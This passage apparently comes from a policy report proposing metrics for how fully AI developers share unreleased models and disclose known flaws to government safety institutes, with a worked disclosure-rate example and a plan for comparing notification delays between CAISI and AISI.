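| Unreleased models supplied | Share of major models that arrive at least 30 days before release, with a version that has no safeguards | The developer may keep its best model for internal use |
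| Problems disclosed unprompted | Share of the serious problems a developer knew about that it reported before anyone asked | The institute cannot count problems it never hears of |

The problems a developer leaves out of its reports are the hardest to measure, but an institute can estimate them from its own tests. Suppose CAISI finds 20 serious flaws in a model, and the developer had already reported 12 of them. An auditor checks the developer's dated records for the other eight and finds that its engineers knew about five. The developer could not fairly be blamed for the three it had missed, so it disclosed 12 of the 17 flaws it knew about, or 71 percent. The estimate would leave out any flaw that CAISI's testers missed, and the auditor would need the developer's permission to see the records.

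Comparing the two institutes would help isolate the effect of the NSA's role. If the same developers took a median of four days to notify each institute before June 2026, and afterwards took four days to tell AISI but twelve to tell CAISI, the change in the US would be a likely cause. The comparison is imperfect because AISI has its own ties to GCHQ. Government instructions can also distort the count of models, as the White House's September request to hold models back from AISI would have done. A delay ordered by the government is not evidence of how willing the developer is to share, so each institute should record who requested any delay.
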